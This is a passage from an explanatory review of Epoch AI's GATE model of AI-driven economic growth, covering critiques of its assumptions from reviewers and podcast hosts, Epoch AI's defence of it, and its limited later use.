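Another question was why larger training runs should make AI cheaper to run, when the largest models usually cost the most per unit of text. Epoch AI's documentation partly answers this. Its minimum running costs assume that developers have used as much extra training as possible to make a system cheap to run, so a larger training run need not produce a larger model. But the equations have no separate term for model size.

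Golub thought taxes and subsidies on AI investment were the easiest improvement. AI companies receive only some of the benefits of their research and bear only some of the harm, so he wasn't sure they invest too little. GATE's R&D wedge covers only part of this, because it doesn't apply to chips.

He thought such measures could have large effects on timelines. In GATE, applying them to chips would probably have a moderate effect. If a tax doubled the price of chips and their value to the planner stayed the same, the planner's spending on them, excluding the tax, would fall by about 60%. With the other settings at their defaults, that would delay full automation by one to two years.

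The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt spent about three hours on his review and skimmed some of the paper. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for new chip factories. But he called some of its assumptions "fatal", because in his view they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. He couldn't see how the model dealt with three things:

- falling returns to software research as software approaches its limits
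- AI becoming better at research as developers train it with more compute
- AI building chip factories faster, or finding a way to do without them

The published model does include the first, since software progress slows as it nears the ceiling. Greenblatt is right about the other two. Research in GATE depends on money, and the chip adjustment cost follows the same formula however capable AI becomes. The model can count an AI that works at twice human speed as two digital workers, but it can't represent work that no number of people could do.

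Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation, and he couldn't tell which settings caused the difference. He also asked whether including inference compute mattered. It does, because longer inference brings full automation forward by about five years if training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

Both reviewers criticized the paper's presentation and wanted it to show example scenarios. Golub found no clear idea in it that he could briefly explain to a colleague. Greenblatt was unsure who the paper was for, and thought Davidson's takeoff report was more useful to AI forecasters.

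### Growth of 23% in 2027

Soon after GATE's release, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed it in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They began with the model's default prediction that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. Before discussing the model, both put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Afterwards, Fradkin said he had raised his estimate only a tiny amount. Benzell stayed at one in a thousand and said that thinking it through had, if anything, made him more doubtful.

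Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome so many obstacles in two years, including housing shortages, clinical trials and political disputes. Benzell pointed out that a global average includes people who mine by hand or clean for a living. He guessed that even if AGI arrived immediately, it could do only about a quarter of all work without new equipment, and employers would have to automate all of that work by 2027.

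By GATE's formula, automating a quarter of tasks could be enough to raise output by a third, even with capital fixed and nobody changing jobs, if AI did those tasks in unlimited amounts. The hosts' case is therefore strongest on how quickly output would rise. They mentioned the productivity J-curve, in which firms first put money and effort into reorganising around a new technology and see the extra output only years later.

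Both agreed that scaling up AI was likely to produce very powerful systems. Benzell gave some chance to an intelligence explosion within a few years, but doubted that it would show up in economic output so quickly.

The hosts also tried to get a less dramatic future out of the model. With the most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter, it still projected 10% growth in 2030. He thought a planning tool should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff. GATE does have an option the hosts didn't mention, a cap on the share of tasks that AI can ever do. With a 20% cap, further automation could raise output by only about a fifth in total if capital stayed fixed and workers could change tasks.

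Benzell objected mainly to the planner. A year earlier, he had advised Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated the GATE project, to let users choose the saving rate. He argued that the planner's welfare calculation does little except determine saving, and does so unrealistically. Full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. He also wanted settings for regulation and government budgets.

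He also objected that GATE treats all training compute as a single effort, although rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. He suggested dividing the compute by five, for the five leading AI companies, and guessed that this might delay the model's dates by only a year. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the delay would be 1.4 years.

Benzell began 90% confident that a model like this would be useful for scenario planning, but ended by saying that it wasn't yet a practical tool. Both hosts thought its main value was in helping technologists and economists talk to each other, because its assumptions are clear enough for people to argue about.

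In online discussions of the launch, some readers thought GATE made AI look too weak. One claimed that it understated the effects of AI over the next decade or two, and quoted Epoch AI's warning that the model's predictions are likely to be poor close to and after full automation. The warning is weak support for that claim, because the default settings produce an enormous boom long before full automation. Greenblatt's point about superhuman AI supports the claim better.

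Others objected to what the model leaves out. One commentator worried that because GATE omits regulation and social resistance, it couldn't show the most useful thing to know, which is what to expect if there is no takeoff. Another reader saw little point in a forecast that assumes AI doesn't wipe out humanity. Someone replied that lessons from a simplified case can still apply outside it.

### Epoch AI's defence

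Potlogea and Ho don't believe the 2027 figure either, but they defend GATE as a source of qualitative lessons. The main lessons they draw are that AI could speed up growth more easily than they had expected and that the world may be investing far too little in AI.

The second lesson depends heavily on the numbers. If realistic obstacles reduced the planner's best investment from 24% of output to 1%, it would be close to what the largest technology companies already spend, leaving almost no underinvestment to explain. The lesson about growth is more robust because it held with every add-on, but the add-ons covered only a few of the possible obstacles.

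Their conclusion about confidence is more modest. Their example of an extreme sceptic is someone who sees less than a 1% chance that growth above 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century, while their extreme optimist sees a chance of more than 99%. GATE is a reasonable argument against both kinds of certainty, but it has little bearing on Benzell and Fradkin's estimate, which was for a single year.

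Potlogea and Ho also take GATE's results more seriously because sceptics find the model too aggressive while some AI researchers find it far too conservative.

Criticism from both sides is very weak evidence that a model is right. If a model predicts growth of 15% a year, people who expect 3% will call that too high and people who expect 100% will call it too low, whichever of the three figures turns out to be right. Mixed criticism is still some evidence, because if every informed critic had complained in the same direction, that would have been a warning sign.

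Both groups could also be right. GATE may make the early boom too fast because it leaves out robots and delays in adoption, and later progress too slow because it leaves out AI researchers. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out in the date of full automation, so it would be useful to estimate the effect of each omission.

Potlogea and Ho also worry that if they kept adding obstacles to the model until growth looked normal, they would only be forcing it to produce the answer they wanted, so they made the cautious features optional.

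They are right that a result chosen in advance proves nothing, but there is independent evidence for many obstacles. Chip factories take years to build, and a bricklaying AI needs a robot. Leaving these obstacles out also affects the result, because it makes growth faster. It would be better to base the size of each obstacle on evidence about it and accept whatever growth follows. Potlogea and Ho didn't fully do this with their own add-ons, since they give no source for a wedge of 10 or for the 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks.

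Matching GATE to today's investment wouldn't settle the question in advance either, because versions that give the same results for 2026 can still give very different dates for full automation. Epoch AI has since moved towards this view. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) describes the remaining work as calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters until the predictions are realistic.

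### Later use

A week after GATE's launch, Ege Erdil, who started the project, presented it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025). Outside researchers appear to have made little use of it since.

In its launch post, Epoch AI promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future" and said it would work with users on the most important limitations. Potlogea and Ho's article followed in June 2025, but the technical paper doesn't seem to have appeared. In late 2026, the Epoch AI documentation still listed a sensitivity analysis as planned and left productivity growth to future versions.

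In its impact report, Epoch AI calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of and claims that the model is already helping economists and researchers, but gives no examples. None of the ten testimonials in the report mentions GATE, though several praise Epoch AI's data or its capabilities index. Epoch AI also briefed members of the US Congress and advised the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, but the report doesn't connect GATE with any of this work.

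Epoch AI planned a different interactive model for 2026, which would extend trends in revenue and compute over the next few years. It didn't list an update to GATE among its plans. One of the October 2026 reports on its *Economic impact of AI* page is about how many AI agents could run on the chips shipped through 2027. This measure is similar to GATE's count of digital workers, but covers a much shorter period.

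In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch AI staff member acknowledges that GATE is difficult to use. The article describes a model with more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and add-ons that can make simulations especially unstable. Greenblatt had similar trouble earlier, when simulations ran slowly and one never finished.

The staff member used GATE to test whether AI could do Epoch AI's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was given the paper, the original web page and descriptions of the graphs, and had to rebuild the interactive version. It produced a working website, but many of the predictions were far from the official ones. Predicted growth, for example, was much lower. The staff member gave a 10% chance that an AI system would succeed at the first attempt by the end of 2026. The conflicting parameter values in the paper may have made the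 task harder for people as well as AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to start a company, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that AGI would take about another three decades. Benzell and Fradkin had read GATE's default date as 2035 or 2040, at least 15 years before that. The definitions may differ, but the gap fits Epoch AI's statement that the model's outputs are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

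Among later papers, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites GATE. The climate study of AI investment builds on DICE rather than GATE. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* names work by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and the AI Futures Project as the standard growth-theory models of AI progress.

Those models concentrate on research, as does much of the newer work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues include the wider economy in their theory, but they do not estimate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration once economic feedback is included. They leave that to future work.
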